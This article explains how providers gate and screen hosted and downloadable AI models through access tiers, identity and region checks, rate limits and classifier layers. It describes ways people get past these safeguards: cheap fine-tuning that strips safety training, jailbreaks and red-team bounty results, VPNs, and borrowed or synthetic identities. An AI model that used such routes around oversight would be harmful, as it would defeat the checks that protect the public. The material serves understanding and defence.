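# Safeguards for Model APIs and Downloadable Model Libraries

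## Hosted models, downloadable models and ease of access

Companies and researchers give people access to AI models in two main ways. Some host a model on their own computers and answer requests that customers' software sends over the internet. The software does this through an API (application programming interface), a connection with fixed formats for requests and answers. Others publish the model's weights as files that people can download and run themselves. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that the model uses to turn an input into an output. People usually download them from a model library, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai.

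A provider, the organisation that runs a hosted model or publishes a downloadable one, has to decide how easily strangers can use its model. The model may help someone commit fraud or build a weapon if access is too easy, but students, small firms and safety researchers lose a useful tool if access is too hard. Both kinds of model are widely used. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only as hosted services, while Hugging Face holds more than two million downloadable models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025.

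### What happens on each route

A customer of a hosted model opens an account and receives an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account. The customer's program sends the key with each input, such as a question or an image. The provider's server checks the key and the account's quota, and may run the input through a filter. The model then computes an answer on the provider's hardware, and the customer never receives a copy of the model. A second filter may check the answer before the server returns it. The provider bills the account, usually by the token (a word or part of a word). A web chatbot works in much the same way, except that the provider also writes the customer's program.

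Users who download a model receive the model itself, which *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a file of billions of numbers, most commonly 16 bits each, plus configuration files. A software package such as PyTorch loads the numbers into memory, and the model runs on the user's chosen machine with no connection to its maker. The user can also change the numbers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can give a model a new speciality or make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing.

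A downloaded model file may not come from the original provider. Longpre and colleagues found a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, one of these intermediaries, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for the developer DeepSeek.

The two routes leave the provider with very different powers:

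| | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The provider can record requests and answers and trace them to an account | Nothing comes back from the user's machine; the provider sees only public signs, such as forum posts and re-uploaded versions |
| Filters | They run on the provider's servers, out of the customer's reach | The provider can supply a filter with the model; the user can leave it out |
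| Updates | One change reaches every customer | A new version reaches only those who choose to install it |
| Revoking access | The provider can slow, suspend or close an account, or retire the model | The provider can take down its own page; existing copies keep working |
| Marking AI output | The provider can add a watermark to each answer | The user can run the model without the watermark |

Toh and Jain give much the same list of the powers a host keeps, and add the power to investigate abuse after the fact. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out two drawbacks for customers: a hosted model can change without notice, and monitoring exposes sensitive or proprietary data to the provider. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines avoids both problems because nobody outside the hospital can change the model or supervise its use.

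### Three meanings of "unsafe model"

People call a model unsafe for three different reasons, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

A model can be dangerous even if nobody built it to do harm, because the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make it valuable also make it useful to an attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025. On a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model of the time, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Other downloadable models did about as well, so the result is hard to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one approach is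 to judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. By that measure, when many similar models are available, each new release can look harmless even as the total risk grows.

People can also build or adapt models for harmful purposes. Examples include GPT-4chan, a text generator trained on posts from a message board notorious for abuse, and image models tuned to produce sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Such models need not be powerful, so tests of general ability tend to miss them, but their names and descriptions may be enough to identify them.

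Finally, a model file can carry an ordinary computer attack. Some older file formats store instructions for rebuilding the model, which the loading program executes. An attacker can add commands that run as soon as the user opens the file. The newer safetensors format avoids this by storing the weights as plain data. Checking files at scale takes a lot of computing, so *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) listed 555,755 model repositories on Hugging Face but analysed only the 4,023 most downloaded. Here the person who downloads the model is the victim, whereas in the other two cases that person may well be the culprit. Sidhpurwala and colleagues draw a similar line between AI security, which protects the system from attackers, and AI safety, which protects people from the system. API customers are largely safe from malicious model files because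 they never open them.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the case for hosting models as a safety measure. The field was then debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and findings researchers should publish. Shevlane thought this debate too narrow, because a model file is a tool as well as information that people can copy and inspect. If developers can only choose what information to publish, he argued, users end up with either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. He gave the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it.

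Structured access means giving people limited use of a model while withholding the information behind it. It requires two sets of controls. *Use controls* govern who may use the model and for what. A developer can train them into the model or build them into the procedure for getting access, for instance by vetting applicants. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting around those limits by retraining or copying the model. In principle, a developer can apply both to software on the user's own machine, using licence keys or encrypted weights. Shevlane considers this difficult and prefers the cloud, where the developer can monitor use, block accounts and change the rules later.

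His main example was GPT-3, a text model that OpenAI offered through an API. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (such as extracting keywords), those it forbade (such as spam) and those it judged case by case (such as writing social media posts). It also discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots. A provider that hosts its model can loosen its rules as easily as tighten them, and in November 2022 OpenAI released an open-ended chatbot of its own, ChatGPT.

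Shevlane considers the objection that structured access lets a few companies with commercial interests decide who may do what with a model. He answers that open release gives each user a freedom but no say over how others use the technology, so it falls short of democratic control. He adds that free availability often favours those who already have power. For example, an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their employer. Both points seem partly right, but neither shows that hosting spreads power any better. Shevlane accepts that this would require wider governance, such as government standards or independent bodies. The case for hosting is therefore weaker where such oversight is missing.

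### The Partnership on AI categories

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, turned the choice of route into a practical lookup. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) grew out of a first version from October 2023. It covers foundation models, large models that others adapt to many tasks. A provider picks one of three levels of capability, from specialised to frontier, and one of four types of release:

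- **Open access:** the public can obtain at least the weights.
- **Restricted API and hosted access:** people use the model only through an interface that the provider controls.
- **Closed development:** only staff and a few outside testers use it.
- **Research release:** the provider shares a limited model to demonstrate an idea, without offering it as a finished product.

Partnership on AI still uses these four types. In July 2024 it extended the guidance to the firms that adapt, host and build on open models, and that November it issued the most recent version as separate checklists. Its checklist for hosted frontier models calls for identity or eligibility checks, rate limits (caps on how fast an account can send requests), content filters and continuous monitoring. For open models, the emphasis is on testing before release, documentation and licences.

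The guidance is meant to be stricter for models that are more capable and more widely available, yet the full set of 22 guidelines applies to frontier models under *restricted* access. This is probably because the guidance discourages open release of frontier models until their providers have shown adequate safeguards. It is hard to say whether any of this reduces harm. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a later Partnership on AI review of 13 providers and notes that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown.

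### Ease of access as a scale

Four categories are too coarse to show how hard it is for a particular person to obtain a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, had already described six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Solaiman and colleagues later separated availability from accessibility, since a free file is of little use to someone who cannot run it. They estimated in early 2025 that running the open model DeepSeek v3 at home required eight graphics processors costing about $256,000, excluding servers. DeepSeek's own API charged $1.10 per million output tokens for the same model.

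The effect of a barrier depends on the user. Curious users try things because they are available and give up at the first obstacle. Careless users have a legitimate purpose but skip the warnings. Determined users intend harm and will spend time and money to cause it.

A one-click demo on a web page does nothing to keep attackers out, so preventing misuse depends entirely on the provider's filters and monitoring. Solaiman and colleagues note that attackers have consulted popular chat interfaces in connection with terrorist attacks. Honest users get easy access too, but they encounter mistaken refusals and cannot adapt the model.

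Getting an **API key** requires an account and usually a means of payment, and using it takes a little programming. These requirements deter many people who are only curious. Careless users still get access, but the provider can identify their accounts and warn them. A determined person can give false details or use a stolen key. Legitimate users pay fees and send their data to the provider, and some live in countries it does not serve.

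A **gated download** releases the files only after the user accepts terms, gives some details or wins approval. It deters casually curious users and shows careless ones the terms at least once, but a determined user can get a copy from anyone who has already passed. The burden on everyone else is considerable. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face. Access and licensing was the most common topic, coming up 137 times, 113 of them in threads about general-purpose language models. Meta's Llama family stood out. People who pass a gate smoothly have little reason to post about it, so these figures do not show what share of users a gate delays. For some frontier models, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a stricter gate that would admit only credentialed researchers, which someone would have to pay to run.

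With an **open download**, the only remaining barriers are hardware and skill. These are low for small models, some of which run on a personal computer. For the largest models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Only the more capable groups can rework a very large model, but the skill barrier protects the public only until one of them strips out the safeguards and re-releases the result, which ordinary users can then download directly.

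A model that is easier to access is therefore not necessarily less safe. The demo is the easiest of the four to use, and the provider keeps full control of it, while a huge open model is awkward to run and nobody controls it. A provider can also change the type of access it offers over time. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework with the safety group Concordia AI, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights last. The order matters because a provider can publish a model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards.

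### Why the routes need different safeguards

A company that hosts a model can fix a weak filter after an attack. A provider that publishes weights must test what the model can do without its refusals and keep dangerous material out of the training data before release. After that, it depends on libraries and other firms for further safeguards. Tse and colleagues conclude that a downloadable model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Hosted models are also vulnerable. Toh and Jain cite work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API, although the provider could in principle have noticed and cut off the account.

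Many open models are available both through an API and as downloads. DeepSeek runs an API for models whose weights it also publishes, and outside companies sell API access to Llama. In its guidance, Partnership on AI treats such hosted access as part of an open release. It expects hosting services to monitor use and enforce their terms, but accepts that monitoring may be infeasible for downloaded copies. Anyone a host turns away can download the model instead. The host's safeguards still matter for people who lack the hardware or skill to run the model themselves, but Partnership on AI says it is unclear how many users prefer the hosted version to their own copy.

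## Deciding who may use a hosted model

A provider that hosts its model can turn customers away before the model answers any requests. OpenAI and Anthropic now give most new customers access quickly and reserve stricter checks for those who want more powerful features or whose accounts look suspicious. OpenAI initially took the opposite approach, judging what each customer planned to build.

### OpenAI's application review, 2021 and 2022

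GPT-3 had a waiting list until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) opened sign-up to developers in supported countries. Developers could start experimenting immediately, but OpenAI still reviewed the applications they built before launch. It also banned some content, including adult material, because its systems could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists the main steps in the rise and end of this review:

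- February and March 2021: OpenAI made clear that it did not allow tweet and Instagram generators, and added detailed requirements for uses it judged case by case.
- March 2022: It reorganised its guidelines under the name "App Review".
- June 2022: It sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements.
- 25 October 2022: Developers still had to submit their applications, but could launch without waiting for approval if they followed the rules.
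- 9 November 2022: OpenAI stopped requiring registration and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring.

On OpenAI's developer forum, one participant in the thread *New Open AI App Review Process* called the October change "a sort of self-assessment". Developers could launch sooner, but they risked losing their investment if OpenAI later found a breach. In a notice quoted in another thread, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI said it made the November change because it believed monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble at the start.

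The first half of that explanation is plausible. A reviewer sees only a description of a product, but an API key works for any request, so a customer approved for a copywriting tool could later use the key for something else. The review workload was also growing, since OpenAI already had tens of thousands of developers in November 2021. But monitoring begins only once a customer has access, whereas a reviewer could have stopped an openly harmful product before it had any users.

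Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, kept a registration form for longer than OpenAI did. As late as 2024, according to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, customers could use the models only for purposes they had selected when registering, and had to submit the form again to add another. OpenAI brought back checks before access in 2025, but mainly checked who the customer was.

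### Registration and payment

To open an account, a customer typically gives an email address or phone number and accepts the provider's terms. This deters some casual abusers, but the provider learns almost nothing about the person, and anyone with a second email address can sign up again. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids automated account creation and the use of another account to get around a ban, which suggests that registration alone does not keep people out.

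The provider can learn a little more from payment details. A bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity, and the billing address suggests which country the customer is in. Requiring payment also makes it more expensive to open accounts in bulk. The check fails when someone uses a stolen card or pays on another person's behalf. It also blocks some honest customers who have no card that works internationally.

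### Region and age limits

Providers choose which countries they serve. They can estimate a customer's location from the customer's internet address, phone number and billing details. A virtual private network (VPN) disguises the internet address by routing traffic through another country. Some users in China reach ChatGPT and Claude this way, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

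A company's location is also a poor guide to who controls it. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the existing regional limits to exclude any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an unsupported region. One reason Anthropic gave was that such companies could use Claude to improve their own AI through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. An Anthropic executive expected the effect on revenue to be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", Free Malaysia Today reported.

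Russian media reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the country lists from May and November and found them identical. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, mostly clarified existing rules. Under the regional rules, Anthropic refuses service to:

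- people who are physically in an unsupported region, such as Russia or China;
- companies registered in such a region, and their employees even when they work elsewhere;
- companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly.

The second and third rules are the hardest to enforce. An employee can sign up privately without naming an employer, and a company's registration number does not show who ultimately owns it.

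Anthropic limits its consumer product to adults and asks new users to confirm that they are at least 18. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes what happens if the company then detects signs that a user is a minor. It disables the account and restores it if the user passes an age check through Yoti, an outside verification company. A child who lies at sign-up and gives no further sign of being a minor will therefore get access, and an adult mistaken for a minor has to pass the check to regain it. The age limit applies to Anthropic's own app. Businesses that use the API to build products for minors follow separate guidelines.

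### Identity and organisation checks

An identity check, called "know your customer" in banking, uses documents to verify who a customer is instead of relying on the customer's word. OpenAI introduced one for API customers in April 2025, called Verified Organization. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), passing it unlocked advanced models and extra features. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic began its own checks in April 2026.

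OpenAI and Anthropic verify only some users. OpenAI may ask for verification before a customer can use certain products, features or models. Anthropic asks for it when users want certain capabilities, and as part of routine integrity checks and other safety measures. EconoTimes adds that unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can also lead to a check.

Both companies want to see the original document, and they reject scans, screenshots and digital IDs. The photo on the document can then be compared with a selfie, and the name with the details of the account. The requirements differ in other ways, as OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* set out:

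| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Government photo ID from a supported country or territory; a selfie if requested | Government photo ID from most countries; a live selfie if requested |
| Organisations | Legal name, address, official documents, and the organisation's activities or intended use; a tax or registration number and proof of authority if requested | Legal name, address and registration number; photo ID of the person applying, and a live selfie if requested |
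| Trying again | Only if the notice or product offers a retry or appeal; one account or organisation per person | Several attempts, then a help form |
| After a failed check | Nobody can override the result by hand; the customer keeps existing access | Support staff can look at the case |

OpenAI asks organisations about their intended use, which revives a small part of its old application review. Its one-account rule also makes bans more effective, because a banned customer can easily get a new email address but needs another person's document to verify again.

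A successful check shows that someone with a matching face held a genuine-looking document up to a camera, but not what that person intends to do or who will use the account later. At OpenAI, the check mostly controls access to more advanced features, and people who fail it keep the access they already had. OpenAI may also require identification to establish whether someone is eligible to use its services at all, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* allows no exceptions to that process.

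### Spending and rate limits

A verified customer may still face rate limits and a spending limit, which caps the account's bill. Providers commonly give new accounts low limits and raise them as payments clear. OpenAI lists sufficient usage or budget limits among the things a customer may still need after verification.

Rate limits work best against abuse that depends on volume, such as spam or mass queries meant to copy a model. They also protect honest customers, because a thief can run up only a limited bill on a stolen API key before someone notices. They do little against a person who needs one dangerous answer. Even a cap of ten requests a minute allows 14,400 a day, and a determined customer can spread the work over several accounts. This is one reason providers combine rate limits with identity checks.

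### Special approval for sensitive abilities

A security engineer testing a company's server sends a model much the same requests as an intruder would, and the text of a request does not prove that the server's owner agreed to the test. A filter strict enough to stop the intruder will therefore also block the engineer. In 2026 providers dealt with this through programmes in which they vet users and give those they approve more access than the public gets.

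Anthropic's real-time safeguards can block some answers about cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic says that a block does not by itself mean the user broke its policy. Users whose legitimate work is blocked can apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program, each of which has its own eligibility criteria. The usage policy permits security research if it is done on systems the user owns or operates, with the owner's authorisation, or within an authorised scheme for finding and reporting flaws. Applicants to the cyber programme would presumably have to show that their work meets one of these conditions.

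OpenAI announced an expansion of Daybreak, its cyber-defence initiative, in August 2026. Its *Security* news page also lists a post from the same day about putting its frontier cyber models "in more trusted hands", and an offer for "frontline defenders" in September. OpenAI also grants selected partners exceptions to its usage policy after considering who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards around it and how the partner promises to comply. The partner may have to sign written terms, and the exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. National security agencies, intelligence services and police need this kind of approval from OpenAI before using its models for their work.

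Anthropic's verification programmes adjust a filter that sometimes blocks permitted work, while OpenAI's exceptions permit uses that its policy otherwise forbids. Anthropic also changes its rules, but only for certain government customers, whose contracts tailor the restrictions to their legal powers. Someone who misuses an exception to the rules can do more harm than someone who misuses a filter adjustment, which may explain why OpenAI ties each exception to a single use.

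Vetted access carries a risk because the people most likely to pass vetting are often those who could do the most with the model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "asset gain" for the extra capability that comes from combining a model with restricted data, expertise or equipment that its developers lacked when they tested it, such as undisclosed software flaws or data on non-public pathogens. A biologist with a laboratory is a more credible applicant than a stranger without one, but also more dangerous if the application is dishonest or someone steals the account. Goemans and colleagues say the size of this effect is very hard to estimate because the assets are secret or restricted.

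Large firms have tended to get special approval more easily. For example, Microsoft accepted requests to loosen Azure's content filters or abuse monitoring only from "managed" customers and partners, meaning those who worked with a Microsoft account team, which a two-person security firm was unlikely to have.

### Government limits on model release in 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models. It blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models, only days after their release, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026). The Commerce Department acted on 12 June under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. This forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the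 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The models returned on 1 July.

A provider that does not know its users' nationalities has few ways to obey such an order. It can withdraw the model from everyone or start checking identity documents. Techzine suggested that Anthropic had the second option in mind when it revised its privacy policy to allow identity checks on Free, Pro and Max users. This is probably not the full explanation, because Anthropic had begun checking identities in April, and the revised policy took effect on 8 July, a week after the models came back.

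Also in June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. That seems fair for the Anthropic models, which the company could not keep offering. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed to a request, although a request is hard to refuse from a government that can impose export controls. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Without that information, other providers and the public cannot tell what a model must do to pass.

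### Privacy, exclusion and borrowed identities

Identity checks require users to submit a passport and an image of their face to use software. In April 2026, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported concern that Anthropic would use this information for other purposes. Anthropic denies this and says it does not train models on the data. Persona Identities, the outside company that runs the checks, collects and holds the images. Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal. Contracts limit what Persona may do with them.

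These promises address the worry about training but protect less against leaks or government demands, since Persona still holds the images and Anthropic makes an exception for valid legal requests. A verified account also connects a real name to everything its owner asks the model, which may make researchers who study extremism or weapons uncomfortable even if they trust the provider.

Small developers have a different complaint. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, an independent developer described adding a payment method, uploading an ID and completing the selfie check. The system reported success, but the settings page then showed a rejection and offered no second attempt, so the developer could not use GPT-5 through the API. OpenAI gives no further details about individual decisions. Its best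 reply is that people who fail keep the access they already had, but that does not help a small firm whose product needs the newer model. Successful applicants rarely write forum posts, so we cannot tell from such complaints how often the checks go wrong. EconoTimes notes that by 12 November Anthropic had published no total for identity checks or account closures either.

Foreign users face a further problem because a passport shows citizenship, which is poor evidence of where people are, which company employs them and who owns that company, the subjects of Anthropic's regional rules. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who lost their accounts after verifying with Russian documents. One of the Russian passport holders in Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) was a paying subscriber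 in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and it also bans accounts for other reasons, such as repeated policy violations.

Users with Chinese passports gave EconoTimes conflicting reports of Anthropic's checks. Some kept their access after a check, but one passed on 31 October and then lost the account after a second review on 12 November. A simple ban on Chinese passports would not produce that pattern, so Anthropic is probably weighing other evidence that users cannot see. OpenAI's approach is easier to predict. It looks at which country issued the document and accepts residence permits and driving licences, so foreigners who live in a supported country can often use local papers.

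The stated purpose of the regional rules is to keep companies that answer to rival governments from using Claude. That purpose applies less clearly to individual researchers. A Russian biologist at a university in Europe may be outside any unsupported region and not work for a Russian company. If a check blocks that person by mistake, the provider gains no security. Independent safety researchers of any nationality can face a similar barrier, because OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" without its approval.

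People with money can pay to get past identity checks. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* ("Claude's passport control has created a strange business"), reports that Chinese sellers have turned to synthetic documents and to real people who act as account holders for someone else. A live selfie check can catch a crude forgery, but not a hired stand-in who shows their own face and passport. The argument for identity checks is that they raise the price of an account. If each document can verify only one account, a seller needs a new person for every account, and the provider can ban that person permanently. This should discourage small-scale abuse, but a well-funded group can pay the higher price, and its verified account may then look more trustworthy than an unverified one.

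### Identity checks at cloud providers

Someone turned away by every model provider can still rent computers from a cloud company and run a downloaded model on them. Several proposals would therefore have cloud companies check customers' identities, either instead of model providers or in addition to them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

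Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, give a newer reason to look at the cloud. Most AI safety rules rely on testing a model before release, which assumes that training largely determines what the model can do. But a user can often get better results from the same model by letting it compute for longer, a method the researchers call "inference gain". They cite an experiment in which a version of the downloadable model Qwen3 with four billion weights performed about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by generating many attempts and combining them. They also note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

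If extra computing can make up for a weaker model, a malicious user has less need to get past the identity check on a strong one. But that user needs a lot of computing power, and cloud companies are an obvious place to get it. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend exploring "cloud governance", which means controls on how people deploy powerful models in the cloud, alongside controls on the models and the companies that make them. Checking cloud customers would be one such control.

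A cloud company is less able than a model provider to judge what it learns about a customer. It knows how many processors a customer rents and for how long, but a drug company and a weapons programme might rent the same number. To tell them apart, it would have to ask customers what they are doing, as OpenAI did in 2021, or inspect their work, which customers with confidential data would resist. The check would not cover small models that run on a personal computer. A determined group could also rent from a company in a country without such a rule, so many countries would have to adopt the check for it to stop such a group. Goemans and colleagues accept that governance beyond the model faces practical, legal and technical barriers, some of which may be insurmountable.

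## Screening requests, answers and fine-tuning jobs

A verified customer can still ask for something dangerous, so providers also screen requests and answers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they use classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that label a request or an answer as acceptable or suspect. Providers that let customers fine-tune a hosted model have to screen those jobs too.

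### From request to answer

Suppose a pharmacology student asks Claude Fable 5 how research on snake venom led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The question is harmless, but it concerns a toxin.

An input classifier first scores how likely the question is to be harmful, and the system acts if the score is above the provider's threshold. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists the subjects that Fable 5's classifiers screen for: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and cutting-edge AI development.

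If the question passes, the model may still refuse it or answer only the safe part, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. This layer costs nothing extra to run. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, were first designed to beat this layer.

An output classifier then checks the answer while the model is generating it. Most chat services show each word as soon as the model produces it, so the classifier has to score an unfinished answer and update the score with every token. If the score crosses the threshold, the server stops sending text, and the student may see half a sentence followed by a notice.

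When a classifier fires, the provider can block the request, hand it to a weaker model, or let it through and flag it for review. Anthropic chose the second option for Fable 5 and calls it a "fallback". At the June 2026 launch, it sent flagged questions to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and later switched to Opus 5. The student would still get a decent answer about captopril, while someone planning an attack would get an answer from a model less able to help.

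*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, which Anthropic has used since June, for flagging conversations after the model has answered. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little computing because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both missed. Even so, the method has revealed large-scale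 misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

### What the provider leaves to the customer

The provider runs all of these layers, but API customers must decide what their own product does when one of them flags something. Some of Anthropic's apps switch to a weaker model automatically. The newsletter article *Mythos 5 just got released* (2026) reports that developers using the API get a blocked response unless they build the switch themselves. If they overlook this, their products will fail on some ordinary biology questions.

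Customers also have to enforce any rules specific to their product. A homework site for children may want to keep out swearing and violent stories that the provider allows. Developers can write their own filter or use a ready-made one. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which it made free for API customers in 2022, returns separate scores for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. The developer chooses the thresholds and decides what to do with anything above them.

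Some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep no record of their conversations, so the provider cannot look back for misuse spread over many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for these customers, which entered public beta in November 2026, that flags such misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This protects the customer's secrets, but presumably makes the check more dependent on the customer's cooperation.

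### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get detailed answers to most harmful questions in a subject. The main concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An amateur following a long technical process needs correct help at nearly every step, so a jailbreak that works once is far less useful than one that keeps working.

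The researchers started from a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry was permitted and purifying restricted chemicals was forbidden. A language model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and rephrased these to produce more examples, added simulated attacks and ordinary harmless text, and trained the classifiers on the result. The classifiers need the examples of permitted content to learn what not to block. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real ones.

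The output classifier learned to predict, at every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions, and counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers estimated that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. The testers sent in 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten questions. One seemed to, but the researchers then found a server fault that kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised a flag.

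However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a usable product. The researchers then built a more selective version for chemical weapons and attacked it with automated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the share of these attacks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. The share of ordinary conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000, and running the system took 23.7% more computing. These are good results, but the 3,000 hours of human testing covered the prototype, not this version. Automated attacks usually try variations on known methods, so the second test was probably easier to pass.

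Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the testers' prompts. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and one with trained refusals to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The trained refusals made little difference here because the testers had written these prompts against a model that already had them. Refusals do much more against someone who simply asks a harmful question.

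### The 2026 version

Further testing revealed weaknesses in the first design, which checked questions and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that judges each part of the answer together with the question. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

To reduce the compute required, they arranged the checks in two stages. A lightweight check screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier that uses more compute. Because the first check never refuses requests, frequent false alarms are tolerable. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier first determines whether the content relates to biology.

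In the final design, the low-compute check is a linear probe. As a model writes, it produces many internal numbers at every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. It also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger it. The model computes the internal numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

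If the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. A "serious hole" in this table is an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

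| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious holes per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

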